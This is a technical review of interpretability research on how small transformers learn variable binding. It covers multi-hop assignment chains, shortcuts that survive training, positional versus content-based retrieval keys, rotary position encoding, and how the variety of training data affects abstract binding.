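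For the first hop, the b in q=b has to attend to the 8 rather than another digit, so the vector at the 8 needs to include the name b. Wu and colleagues looked for this name in the residual stream at the input to layer 6. They reduced the stream to its 256 principal components, the directions in which it varies most, and trained linear classifiers with a penalty that kept only the most useful of these. The classifier for the right-hand digit kept 10 components, and the one for the left-hand variable name kept 26. Swapping just these small sets between programs changed the answer as predicted in roughly nine cases out of ten. The right-hand token therefore holds both a value and the name of the variable it is assigned to. In two-dimensional plots of these components, distinct clusters for the digits and names appeared only as training progressed.

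Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered less than a third of the variables' current values, and Wu and colleagues suggest from this that the model tracks only the relevant bindings. These can't be only the bindings on the queried chain, because the query comes last and the causal mask prevents anything at the earlier lines from depending on it. The model must process distractor chains in the same way as the queried chain. A more likely explanation for the probe result is that each right-hand token stores the value of its own line's variable, so most of the values exist in the model but at 16 different positions.

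The trace is less complete for four-hop programs, which have the longest chains. The researchers lost the signal after the second right-hand token, although the finished model answers more than 99.9% of all test programs correctly. The value may travel by several routes at once, in which case patching one position would leave the original digit in place elsewhere and the answer would not change. Patching several positions together could test this.

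### Does each hop work like an induction step?

A formal definition helps to compare the two. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) restates the k-hop induction task of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, in which a single hop from position i leads to

find(i) = max { j ≤ i : Xⱼ₋₁ = Xᵢ }

or to 0 if no such position exists. In words, this is the position just after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, which is where an induction head attends. Following a chain of k hops means applying the function k times. The same paper proves that a one-layer, attention-only transformer with k heads cannot solve the task for k + 1 hops.

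Without its equals signs and newlines, the example program becomes b 8 q b z q z, and each application of the function is exactly an induction step. Starting from the final z, the first application leads to the q after the earlier z, the second to the b after the earlier q, and the third to the 8 after the earlier b.

The real programs need two adjustments. First, the value is two tokens after the variable, so an ordinary previous-token head would store an equals sign at the 8. A head that copies from two positions back would store b instead, and the fixed line format makes this reliable. Second, the nearest earlier b may be a use of the variable rather than its definition. If c=b comes between b=8 and q=b, the most recent b before the last line is followed by a newline. The match must therefore consider only names on the left of an equals sign. Storing each line's left-hand name at its right-hand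 token meets both requirements.

The function and the trained model also follow the chain in opposite directions. The function starts at the query and goes back towards the root, while the trained model carries the value forward from the root, through lines it reads before the query. Both have to match the same pairs of lines.

The swaps of the name components are good evidence that the model stores a key beside its value, which is the first half of a lookup. The second half is less certain, because the two runs used for tracing differ only in the root digit and so reveal only the heads that carry the digit. They don't show which head put b beside the 8, or what makes head 6.5 attend to that line. Wu and colleagues also report no test of whether these heads copy from repeated random sequences, the behaviour by which Olsson and colleagues define induction heads. The claim that each hop is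 an induction step is therefore an inference, though it fits the layout of the stored information well. A direct test would swap the stored names and check whether head 6.5 then attends to a different line.

### Three phases of training

For the first 800 steps, accuracy stayed at about 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. By then the model had learned that the answer is a digit, not a letter or symbol. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed near that level until about step 14,000, when it began rising again, to 99% and eventually above 99.9%. Wu and colleagues date the last phase from step 34,000. They increased the learning rate gradually over the first 750 steps, which may partly explain when the first jump occurred.

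During the plateau, the model mostly answered with the digit on line 1 or, sometimes, the digit on line 2 if there was one. It was right on more than 90% of programs whose answer was on line 1 and about 65% of those whose answer was on line 2. It also did better on long chains than on direct lookups, even though long chains require more hops, because the root of a long chain tends to be on an early line, while the answer to a one-hop query can be anywhere. A rising score on multi-hop questions therefore didn't show that the model could follow hops.

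Training runs with the six random seeds went through these phases at slightly different speeds. To find out what changed inside the original model, the researchers repeated the digit-swapping intervention at successive checkpoints. They looked separately at programs whose answer was not on line 1 or 2, since the early shortcuts fail on those programs.

The model learned to carry a value over short distances before long ones. In one-hop programs, the right-hand token at layer 6 became active first, followed by the query variable at layer 10, and both had high success rates by step 60,000. In two-hop programs, they became active in the same order but later, and the second right-hand token, at layers 7 and 8, also became important. In three- and four-hop programs, the tokens further along the chain, at layers 8 and 9, became active even later and had weaker effects.

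This order shows when a complete route carries the value, not when training built each part of it. A patch to the 8 at layer 6 can change the answer only if later layers already read from that position, and a patch to the query variable at layer 10 works only if the value has already arrived there. The order therefore need not conflict with that of the simpler lookup circuit, in which training builds the output step before the match and the first-layer copy. Clamping individual parts, as Singh and colleagues did for the two-step circuit, could separate when each part forms from when the whole route works.

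The model may learn longer chains later because a head can learn to fetch the 8 from the b in q=b only after the first hop has brought the 8 there. Until then, the second hop has nothing useful to copy, and its training signal is weak.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose another reason why binding appears late and suddenly. An attention head learns to attend to a position in proportion to the attention that it already pays there. If the head strongly prefers a distracting token, the training signal for the correct one is roughly proportional to

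A ≈ exp(−(s′ − s))

where s is the match score of the correct token and s′ that of the distractor. A lead of 5 leaves the correct token with about 0.7% of the attention, and a lead of 10 with less than 0.005%. In a small transformer that Zhao and Du trained on assignments and sums, attention first settled on punctuation-like tokens such as the equals sign. Accuracy rose quickly once the attention had shifted to the variables.

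By this reasoning, a head at the colon whose attention is fixed on line 1 would have trouble learning to attend elsewhere. But the theory only partly explains the trajectory in Wu and colleagues' model. Most of the chain-following happens in other heads and at other positions, where that fixed attention has no direct effect. The preference for line 1 also persisted, whereas a suppressed signal would seem to require it to disappear.

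### Longer chains and other program lengths

Wu and colleagues held out some pairings of variables and numbers from training. They also tested chains of up to 13 hops, although training had included at most four. Accuracy stayed high at every number of hops when the root was not on line 1 or 2, and they take this as evidence of a systematic mechanism.

The circuit the paper describes can't fully explain how the model follows the longest chains. In the traced programs, the value moves about one hop per layer, mostly between layers 6 and 10. At that rate, 13 hops would need more layers than the model has. For the longest chains, the model must either resolve several hops in one layer or use some other method.

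*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes a hypothetical circuit for following such chains, based on work by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, in which each line copies its parent's pointer. Each line points two places up its chain after one step of copying, four after two steps, and eight after three. The number of layers therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops, and 13 hops need four steps. However, this mechanism was not observed in the two-hop reasoning studied in the paper.

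Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) report evidence for a less regular solution in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*. They also trained small transformers from scratch on chains of assignments, but theirs were looped, meaning they ran the same layers several times. They measured how many lines of the chain each layer newly resolved and how far up the chain its heads attended. The two were equal in 108 of 165 steps from one layer to the next. In 49 steps the layer resolved fewer lines than its heads reached, and in 8 it resolved more. A layer can therefore cover several hops if its heads read from further up the chain. Wu and colleagues' model might do the same, but they did not measure this.

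Very long chains also make a program easier in one respect. If the test programs kept their 16 assignment lines, a 13-hop chain leaves only three other lines. With the root on line 3 or later, two of those are lines 1 and 2. This leaves few wrong digits to choose from, and the queried chain is almost always the longest. A model that ignored the query and returned the root of the longest chain would therefore get many of these programs right. Cubic weighting prevents this shortcut from working within the training data, but not for chains of 13. Success at six or seven hops, with other long chains present, would be stronger evidence.

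The model failed most clearly when the researchers varied program length from 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, and it fell faster with more hops.

The dependence on length could arise because an attention head attends a fixed distance back. In every training program, the digit on line 1 is 64 tokens before the final colon, because each of the 16 lines has four tokens. The model uses rotary position embeddings, so its attention heads can use the distance between tokens. A head that attends about 64 tokens back would find the right digit throughout training, but in a 20-line program it would reach line 5. The model tolerates lengths between 14 and 17 lines, which suggests that the distance is only approximate. Wu and colleagues did not test this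 explanation.

When the shortcut failed, the mechanism for following chains often did not supply the answer, which suggests that it is not fully general and handles roots on line 1 poorly. By the time this mechanism formed, the shortcut already answered programs with such roots correctly, so training on them did little to teach the model anything else. This gap does not show up in the model's 99.9% accuracy on ordinary test programs.

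### Whether early shortcuts usually survive

Wu and colleagues conclude that the final solution builds on the early heuristics instead of replacing them. Their evidence is strong for line 1. In programs with the root on that line, patching the colon at layer 2 changed the answer more than 80% of the time, from the early shortcut phase to the end of training. Layer 2 is too early for the digit to have passed along the chain through the heads in the table, so the model must have copied it directly.

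The shortcut for line 2 did not last. When the answer was on line 2, the same patch worked only in the early phase, and the model later used the right-hand tokens. The line 1 shortcut survived in the same run, perhaps because it was right more often, since line 1 always assigns a digit and line 2 often assigns a variable.

The interventions do not show that the chain mechanism reuses parts of the shortcut, as "builds on" could also suggest. The shortcut moves a digit directly to the colon at the start of the network, while the chain mechanism works through the right-hand tokens in the middle layers and reaches the colon near the end. The two coexist, and the chain mechanism overrides the shortcut in programs where line 1 has the wrong digit. It is unknown how the model determines which of the two produces the answer.

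It is also unclear whether the shortcut helped the chain mechanism to form. Comparing the six seeds can't settle this, because the runs differ in their random start but generate programs in the same way. A better test would be to train again with the roots spread evenly over the 16 lines. Answering with line 1 would then rarely be right, so the shortcut might never appear. If the chain mechanism still formed just as fast without it, the shortcut would be a by-product of the sampling scheme rather than a necessary stage of training.

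A shortcut might survive in this setting because the loss is close to zero once the model answers nearly every program correctly, which leaves hardly any gradient to remove a redundant route. Weight decay, which shrinks weights the task does not need, was also weak in this experiment, and the learning rate fell to zero by the end. Longer training with stronger weight decay might have eliminated the shortcut.

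Some of LEGO's shortcut for the last variable may have survived, as the line-1 shortcut did. The LEGO shortcut seemed to disappear, but Zhang and colleagues inferred this from accuracy curves alone. Such curves would not have revealed the line-1 shortcut either, because the model that contains it is almost always right.

A later study of LEGO suggests that the architecture and the order of the training data both affect how a transformer learns the task. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) trained BERT and ALBERT on several related versions of the task, one after another. They examined attention more closely in small models with six layers and one head per layer. In ALBERT, each clause attended mainly to the one before it, as a step-by-step solution would require. In the later layers of BERT, all the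 clauses attended mainly to the same token in the first clause, which the researchers interpret as a shortcut.

They then trained both models on sequences that increasingly combined the separate versions, ending with the full task. ALBERT became about as accurate as a copy trained on the full task from the start. BERT did not, and Redman and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut entrenched by its initial training. They acknowledge that attention patterns alone don't prove that ALBERT follows the chain step by step, and the same caution applies to BERT's shortcut. Still, given the difference between the two models, early heuristics are unlikely to affect all transformers in the same way. Early training seems to have kept BERT from learning a better solution, whereas in Wu and colleagues' model a chain mechanism formed alongside the line-1 shortcut.

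## Why training selects position or content as the retrieval key

The line-1 shortcut in Wu and colleagues' model fails on many training programs, so a better mechanism could lower the loss. But when two circuits give the same answer on every training prompt, the loss doesn't favor either one. In a list of names and foods, for example, one circuit can identify that the queried name is in the second pair and return the second food, while another can find the food that carries a copy of the name. Both are always right in training, so the choice of key must depend on something other than the answers, such as how quickly gradient descent can build each circuit. The two circuits can give different answers on prompts unlike those in training, such as longer lists.

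### How to tell which key a model uses

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed four-pair prompts that distinguish the retrieval keys. Positional, lexical (content-based) and reflexive retrieval each lead to a different answer when the experimenter patches in the last-token vector from another prompt.

The causal mask makes the reflexive route necessary when the answer comes before the queried item in its pair. In the boxes task, for example, the prompt lists statements such as "the pen is in box A", and the question may be which object is in box A. As the model reads the list, the position of A receives a pointer to the pen. The A in the question copies this pointer from the earlier A, and the last token uses it to retrieve the pen.

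Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B. When the answer was the object, which comes first in its pair, blocking the queried word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%, even though they did this only in layers 8 to 12. When the answer was the box, which comes second, they blocked the queried word from attending to any of the listed items, in every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. In that case, the model can use the queried word itself to look up the answer from the last token, without a pointer. The nine pretrained models in their study used a mix of all three kinds of retrieval, but small models trained from scratch can depend almost entirely on one.

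### A task that both keys solve

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained such models on a task with two lists. The first describes coloured shapes, such as a red circle, a green triangle and a blue star. The second gives each shape a label, such as triangle A, circle B and star C, usually in a different order from the first list. The question names only a colour. If the colour is green, the model has to find that the triangle is green and that the triangle's label is A. Only the final answer counts towards the loss, so finding the triangle does not lower the loss by itself.

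The model had 12 layers with four attention heads each and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Because training on the full task was unstable, the researchers began with two objects in a fixed order and a vocabulary of eight colours and eight shapes. They then expanded the vocabulary to 216 of each, increased the number of objects to as many as eight, and shuffled both lists. Shuffling keeps the model from memorizing where the answer is, but the model can still find the queried colour's position in the first list and look for the label whose shape has the same position in that list.

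The finished model was always right on lists of up to eight objects, but its accuracy averaged 37.2% on longer lists. Buzeta and colleagues then trained it on the same task with pictures in place of the first list, using an image encoder with fixed weights to turn the pictures into vectors for the transformer. Next, they trained it on text mixed with images, and then on text alone. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

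Images take up many tokens, 196 each with some encoders, so the model might have adapted to higher position numbers. To test this, the researchers inserted 100 noise tokens between neighbouring pairs in the text. The model could not attend to these tokens, so they only raised the position numbers of the later pairs.

| Training | Accuracy on longer lists | Main retrieval key |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | position |
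| Text, then text with noise | 57.5% | position, with some content |
| Images, then text | 69.5% | content |
| Images, then text, then text with noise | 83.6% | content |

The text results are averages over four random seeds. The image results combine each seed with three encoders and exclude one run that diverged. The gain from adding images to text is about six times its standard error, if we treat the groups as independent. The 12-point lead of images over noise is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so the accuracies alone are weak evidence that images help more than noise does.

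The difference is clearer in the interventions, where all four text-only runs retrieved by position and all 11 image-trained runs retrieved by content. The layer at which the key took effect varied.

According to the paper, no training prompt contained more than eight objects. Its appendix mentions increasing "context capacity" to 32 items, which presumably refers to the number of different labels.

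### Three circuits for the same answer

Buzeta and colleagues found one positional circuit and two content-based ones. This table shows what each circuit stores at the important tokens when the question asks about green:

| Token | Positional | Colour as key | Shape as key |
|---|---|---|---|
| "triangle" in the first list | second place | green | green |
| "triangle" in the second list | second place | green | triangle |
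| "A" in the second list | second place | green | triangle |
| "green" in the question | second place | green | triangle |
| Final token | second place | green | triangle |

In the positional circuit, "green" in the question attends to "green" in the first list and copies its place in that list, and the final token copies the place from there. Likewise, "triangle" in the second list attends to "triangle" in the first list and copies its place, and the label A copies it from the triangle beside it. The final token then attends to the label with the same place, which is A. The circuit matches content to locate the earlier "green" and "triangle", but it connects the two only through their shared place, and no token stores the fact that the triangle is green.

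When colour is the key, "triangle" in the first list copies "green" from the token before it. A previous-token head does this in the two-step lookup circuit. "Triangle" in the second list then attends to the earlier "triangle" and copies the colour, and the label A copies it from there. The final token copies "green" from the question and attends to a label that carries green.

The third circuit also starts by copying "green" to the triangle token. But here the "green" token in the question attends to the shape that carries its colour and copies "triangle" from it, which completes an ordinary two-step lookup. The label A copies "triangle" from its neighbour. The final token copies "triangle" from the question and attends to the matching label.

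To check these accounts, the researchers blocked attention between chosen pairs of tokens (attention knockout) and measured the loss in accuracy. In the text-only models, blocking the connections that carry information about place reduced accuracy most, and no connection between a colour and a shape was critical. Linear probes could read places at the expected tokens but could not read an object's colour at its shape token. In the image-trained models, the connection from each shape to its own colour became critical, and probes could read the colour at the shape token. A failed probe is weak evidence by itself, but the knockout results support the same conclusion.

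Image training consistently led to content as the retrieval key, but whether the key was a colour or a shape depended on the seed and the encoder. The encoders were ResNet-152, ViT-B/16 and DINOv3, which differ in architecture and training.

The positional circuit fails on longer lists because training never required the model to use a ninth place. A colour works as a key at any place, yet accuracy on longer lists still fell well below 100%. This drop is less surprising because a longer list has more competing positions, so the matching position needs a higher score to win. Noise training also helped the image-trained models without changing their key, which suggests that unfamiliar positions caused some of their errors.

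### Why text favoured position and images did not

Buzeta and colleagues suggest that the positional circuit takes less computation, but they did not measure this. There is some support for it in the circuits, since the last match in the positional circuit has to distinguish at most eight places, while a colour or shape key has to work for 216 values. Zucchet and colleagues found that models learn lookup later when the vocabulary is larger, and Singh and colleagues found that models learn a match more slowly when there are more classes. A key with few values may therefore form sooner. Once the model gets the right answers with that key, hardly any gradient remains to build another.

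However, this advantage depends on a place index that the model must first build in its early layers, because its rotary position embeddings change how strongly tokens match at different distances but do not write a place into the residual stream. Building the index might take as much work as copying a colour to the neighbouring shape.

According to Buzeta and colleagues, images remove the advantage of using position because the objects in them have no fixed order. A red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, and its location doesn't help predict the answer. The model has to link colour and shape by content, and it keeps doing so when training returns to text. The last stage of training used text alone, with the same vocabulary as the text-only baseline, yet the two models ended up with different keys. The order of training can therefore determine which key a model uses, even when the final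 data are the same.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. In the formal definition of the task, each object has its own image and the images form a sequence, which would give the objects an order after all, though elsewhere the paper describes shapes on a canvas. Images also differ from text in that an object's colour and shape occupy the same part of the picture. The encoder can represent both in one vector, so the model may not need to combine them itself.

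Other training changes accompanied the images. According to the appendix, image training started from the noise-trained model rather than the plain text-only one. This probably did not change the key, since noise-trained models remained mainly positional. But before the image stage, the model was also trained on an extra text task: naming the shape for a given colour, or the reverse. That task rewards a direct link between colour and shape, which the main task never does. The image stage also used only eight colours and 13 shapes, so a content key had few values to distinguish. Testing the model between the extra task and the image stage, and training a copy on text with the small vocabulary, would show how much the images contributed.

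The researchers also compared three generations of Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, with their vision versions. On text-only retrieval, the vision versions were generally more accurate, and the gap was larger when the model had to go through an intermediate item. In one comparison, the vision version of Qwen 3 reached 76.0% and the language model 62.6%. The ratio of content-based to positional answers after interventions was also higher in each vision version:

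| Generation | Language model | Vision version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.819 | 2.463 |

These ratios come without error estimates, and only the difference for Qwen 3 is large. The comparison doesn't establish that images caused the change, because a vision model has also had further training with its own data mix and settings, and additional text or longer documents could also have changed the key. A fair control would be a copy of the language model that received the same extra training without the images. The comparison also doesn't establish that the higher ratio explains the better accuracy, because both could result from the extra training.

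### How the amount of data can change the key

In a model simple enough to solve mathematically, more data alone can be enough to replace position with content. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed a single attention layer that learns to imitate a fixed target. Each input consists of two tokens, which are random vectors with d dimensions. The target mixes them with the attention pattern

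T = (1 − ω) softmax(x q qᵀ xᵀ / d) + ω A

where x contains the two tokens, q is a hidden direction that determines how well their contents match, and A is a fixed table of weights that depends only on place. At ω = 0 the target depends purely on content, and at ω = 1 purely on position.

The learner adds a known position vector to each token and trains a single weight vector. Cui and colleagues found two important minima of the loss, one where the trained vector lines up with the position vectors and ignores q, and one where it lines up with q and ignores position. The positional minimum is lower when the number of training examples divided by d is below a threshold, and the content-based minimum is lower above it, so the best solution changes abruptly at the threshold. A more positional target, with a larger ω, generally raises the threshold.

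One likely reason is that the learner needs many examples to estimate the d unknown components of q, but it has the position vectors from the start. Once the attention layer had enough data to use content, it outperformed a simple linear model that gives each position a fixed weight. With too few examples, it did worse than the linear model.

The mathematics describes the lowest point of the loss but doesn't show whether gradient descent finds it. The researchers reached the two minima in simulations by starting training near them, using q itself as the starting point for the content-based minimum. From random starts, training could end in either minimum or get stuck elsewhere. The abrupt change from content to position also depends on the form of the target. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) studies a variant in which position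 enters inside the softmax, and there the best solution moves smoothly from content to position as ω increases.

A purely positional pattern can also emerge in a jump of this kind. For example, the previous-token copying that Lavie and colleagues studied appeared abruptly once there was enough data.

This task differs greatly from binding. It has no keys, values or questions, and its output is a weighted mixture of two vectors. More importantly, one of its two solutions fits the target better than the other, so additional examples can reveal which is better. In Buzeta and colleagues' text task, both circuits give the right answer on every list of up to eight objects, so more such lists would never show that the positional circuit is worse. Cui and colleagues' result helps explain why a model trained on little data might settle on position when the task requires content, but it can't explain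 why training would favor one of two correct circuits.

### What the position encoding allows

The architecture also affects the choice, because it determines how easily an attention head can use position. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines a head as positional if its match scores stay in the same places when an experimenter rearranges the vectors it reads, and as symbolic if the scores move with the vectors. A head can be both only if it attends evenly to everything, as untrained heads roughly do.

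A symbolic head in this sense can still belong to a positional circuit. In the last step of Buzeta and colleagues' positional circuit, the final token attends to a label whose vector stores the same position. The attention score depends on what that vector contains, so the head counts as symbolic even though the retrieval key is a position. So we can't determine which key a circuit uses just by classifying its heads.

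Rotary embeddings let one head do either job. They split the query and key vectors into two-dimensional parts and rotate each part by an angle that grows with the token's position. One such part contributes

s = |q| |k| cos(φ + θ(i − j))

to the match score between positions i and j. Here q and k are the two-dimensional parts of the query and key vectors, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and θ is the rotation per position. If θ is very small, the distance i − j hardly matters and the score depends on content through φ. With a larger θ, the score peaks at particular distances. But if θ exceeds 2π/n in a prompt of n tokens, the peak can occur more than once, and the head can no longer single out one place.

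Urrutia and colleagues trained one-head models with a single rotation speed. The models learned to return the token at a given place only when the rotation was relatively fast, and to find a given symbol only when the rotation was slow. They found the same division in Gemma 2 2B, which has many rotation speeds, on a list of 256 names and colours, where slow rotations were associated with symbolic behaviour and moderately fast ones with positional behaviour. Early layers were mostly positional and later layers more symbolic.

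In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention heads of a 12-layer transformer, with one head per layer, during training on two tasks with chains of one to four hops. In the number task, the model steps back by the number of positions given at each token until it reaches a letter. In the letter task, each token is a pair of letters, and the model moves to the pair whose first letter matches the second letter of the current pair. In both tasks, the heads began with nearly even attention and had become clearly positional or symbolic by the time accuracy peaked.

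The number task produced positional heads, which followed the steps, and symbolic heads, which passed the answer on. The letter task produced only symbolic heads. The model learned the number task one hop at a time but learned all the chain lengths of the letter task almost together. Every chain length in the letter task depended on the same symbolic head in the last layer, which formed late. Wu and colleagues' model also had to match names, yet it learned longer chains later, so models that match by content don't always learn every chain length at once. The letter task is simpler than theirs in one respect, since both letters are in the same token and the model doesn't have to copy a name to its value.

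Each of these tasks allows only one kind of key to follow its hops, and training formed the heads that the task required. The trained models could also handle much longer sequences in the letter task than in the number task. This agrees with Buzeta and colleagues' experiment, where the training text allowed either kind of key and content worked better than position on longer lists.

Position encoding affects how much a language model retrieves by position, even when the training data is the same. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied Gur-Arieh and colleagues' interventions to three 665-million-parameter models trained with the same settings. The first used rotary embeddings and unrestricted attention in every layer. The second also used rotary embeddings throughout but limited attention in every other layer to a window of 128 tokens. The third had the same windows but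 no position encoding in the unrestricted layers. After training on 100 billion tokens, the ratios of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones on the boxes task were 0.30, 0.40 and 0.14, in that order. Further training on longer texts brought the first two ratios close together and left the third at about half their level.

Shorter windows alone therefore did not make the models rely more on content, but removing the position encoding from the unrestricted layers did. Linear probes suggest this is because the third model represented positional information less well. But even the first model gave lexical answers 56.6% of the time, whereas Buzeta and colleagues' text-only models relied almost entirely on position. This fits their suggestion that position is a less reliable key in natural language, which is irregular, than in their synthetic lists.

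Enouen and Galhotra also tested 22 publicly available models on 29 tasks. Every model with standard rotary embeddings in all layers relied more on position than every model that varied the encoding between layers. In the standard models, which include the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, positional retrieval was the most common of the three kinds. But Buzeta and colleagues' ratios for models of the same generations and sizes favour content. The two studies used different sets of tasks, and the boxes task in particular favours lexical retrieval, so a ratio measured on one set of tasks does not describe a model in general.

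Whether content is the better key also depends on the prompt. In Enouen and Galhotra's tests on long texts, models without position encoding in the unrestricted layers did better than standard models at finding several relevant items and at answering questions. They did worse when the text contained other keys similar to the queried one, because a model that matches by content can confuse two similar keys even when they are far apart.

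## How the variety of the training data decides whether abstract binding forms

A model needs a retrieval key, whether position or content, only if it looks up the answer in the prompt. If the same pairings recur during training, it can memorize them in its weights instead. Even when the pairings change, a small vocabulary may let it memorize how to respond to particular combinations of tokens. Abstract binding, in which one mechanism works for any tokens, competes with both kinds of memorization. The variety of the training data strongly affects which of the three a model learns first.

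### When models memorize and when they look things up

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. Each class of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorize the labels or, if the class had already appeared in the prompt, copy the label from there.

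The researchers used two tests to find out whether the model took its answers from the prompt or from its weights. In one, they gave unfamiliar characters randomly chosen labels, so the model could find the answer only in the prompt. In the other, the last character was familiar from training but appeared nowhere else in the prompt, so the model could answer only from its weights.

Models relied more on the prompt when more of the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the last character's class appeared three times among the eight pairs. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer, had the same effect, as did giving a class several possible labels or showing it in different people's handwriting. Changes that made models better at looking up labels in the prompt generally made them worse at recalling labels from their weights.

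When all classes were equally common, no model kept both the ability to memorize classes and the ability to look up the labels of new ones. Some models kept both, memorizing the common classes, when class frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common class appears a tenth as often as the most common one. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this law.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a much smaller network, with two single-head attention layers and an MLP that chose the label. Random vectors replaced the images. The network looked up labels with an induction head, which Reddy could reduce to two trainable numbers, one for the first-layer copy and one for the second-layer match. The reduced model, with its MLP, responded to the changes in the data as the full network did.

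Reddy suggests that memorization and lookup develop independently until one of them brings the loss close to zero and the other stops developing. More classes slow down memorization, while more copies of the queried class in the prompt help lookup develop faster. This explanation fits his small network well, but it doesn't fully account for the results of Chan and colleagues, some of whose models first learned lookup and then drifted towards memorized answers. Reddy's network kept its lookup circuit, and he suggests that larger networks may go on slowly memorizing a finite training set.

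The data can also make lookup harder to learn. Reddy normally used 32 labels, with at most eight in any prompt, and the network first learned to guess among the labels in the prompt. When every prompt contained every label exactly once, guessing this way no longer improved accuracy, and the lookup circuit formed in only two of six training runs.

### Li and Webb's tasks and intervention

These experiments show when a model uses the prompt, but not whether it represents the pairings abstractly. Li and Webb tested this with two tasks, drawing new tokens for every prompt. In the ABA/ABB task, the first three tokens are an example of the pattern, so the right continuation is r after `p q p r s` and s after `p q q r s`. In the pair task, a prompt has the form e₁ a₁ e₂ a₂ q, where q repeats one of the two entities and the answer is that entity's attribute.

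The transformers started from random weights and had the configuration of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. In the ABA/ABB task, they had about 86 to 94 million parameters.

In the ABA/ABB task, three heads in the first layer attended from the third token to the earlier token that matched it. Their outputs were similar for all examples of the same rule, whatever the tokens. To test whether the model uses such a general signal, Li and Webb changed the residual stream z at the third token of an ABA prompt to

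z′ = z − m_A + m_B

where m_A is the average of this vector over 1,000 ABA prompts and m_B its average over 1,000 ABB prompts. Both sets contained the same tokens, so the difference between the averages should reflect the rule rather than any particular token. They made the change after every layer at once, and swapped the two averages for ABB prompts. A prompt counts towards the flip rate only if the model then gives exactly the answer that the other rule would require.

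For the pair task, they made the same kind of change at the last token, using one average from prompts that asked about the first pair and another from prompts that asked about the second. They computed the averages with half of the entities and tested the change on the other half.

### Four ways to vary the data

Li and Webb varied the ABA/ABB training data in four ways, and the flip rate rose with variety each time:

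| What varied | Least variety | Flip rate | Most variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens restricted to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The comparison of prompt counts is the least informative of the four. Models trained on very few prompts answered those correctly but failed on new ones, so they had not learned the task, and their low flip rate is unsurprising. In the other three comparisons, the models also correctly answered new prompts of the kind they were trained on.

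A simple count suggests how a model with a small vocabulary can solve the task without an abstract rule. With V tokens, there are 2V(V − 1) possible three-token examples, or 4,900 for a vocabulary of 50. Li and Webb trained on two million prompts, so each example occurred about 400 times, followed by different tokens. A model could memorize which rule each example follows and still get new prompts right, because usually only the last two tokens would be in a new combination. With 500 tokens, there are 499,000 possible examples, each occurring about four times, so memorizing them is much harder. Li and Webb describe the early solution only as statistical, so this account of its form is a guess.

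The comparison between two rules and ten has a similar complication. The two rules are three tokens long, but the ten are five tokens long, and some, such as ABCBA, use a third symbol. With 100 tokens, the ten rules allow almost three million different examples, compared with 19,800 for the two. The higher flip rate may therefore come from the greater variety of examples rather than the number of rules. A fairer comparison would use rules of the same length and with the same number of symbols in both sets.

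When every token is restricted to one role, the third token alone reveals the rule. To see whether models relied on this shortcut, Li and Webb tested them on prompts that reversed the roles. With a vocabulary of 100, models trained with every token restricted could not solve the reversed prompts. With a large vocabulary, models solved them even when every token was restricted and the shortcut had always worked in training. Reddy's account of a race would explain this, because learning the roles of thousands of tokens one by one may take longer than learning a single comparison that works for all of them.

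The flip rates from this experiment are harder to interpret than the accuracies. According to the appendix, Li and Webb measured them on the reversed prompts, which the most restricted models got wrong even without an intervention. A low flip rate on these prompts is therefore weak evidence about how a model solves familiar ones. The training curves for this experiment come from models with 100 tokens, and the flip rate with no restrictions was 98%. In the vocabulary experiment, however, an unrestricted model with 100 tokens had a flip rate of 5%, and Li and Webb don't explain the difference. The two experiments used different numbers of training prompts, and the flip rates may also have been measured at different points in training.

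### Why the flip rate can rise long after accuracy

Li and Webb usually measured the flip rate when accuracy first reached 95%. With a vocabulary of 500 or more tokens, accuracy and flip rate rose together. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate was still low at that point but rose sharply with further training, so a small vocabulary delayed the abstract mechanism but did not prevent it.

Li and Webb compare this delay to grokking, in which a network first reaches nearly perfect accuracy on its training data while doing poorly on new data, then much later abruptly starts to generalize (*ILDR*, 2026). Li and Webb's models already did well on new prompts before the flip rate rose, so their late change was not a shift from memorizing prompts to generalizing in this sense.

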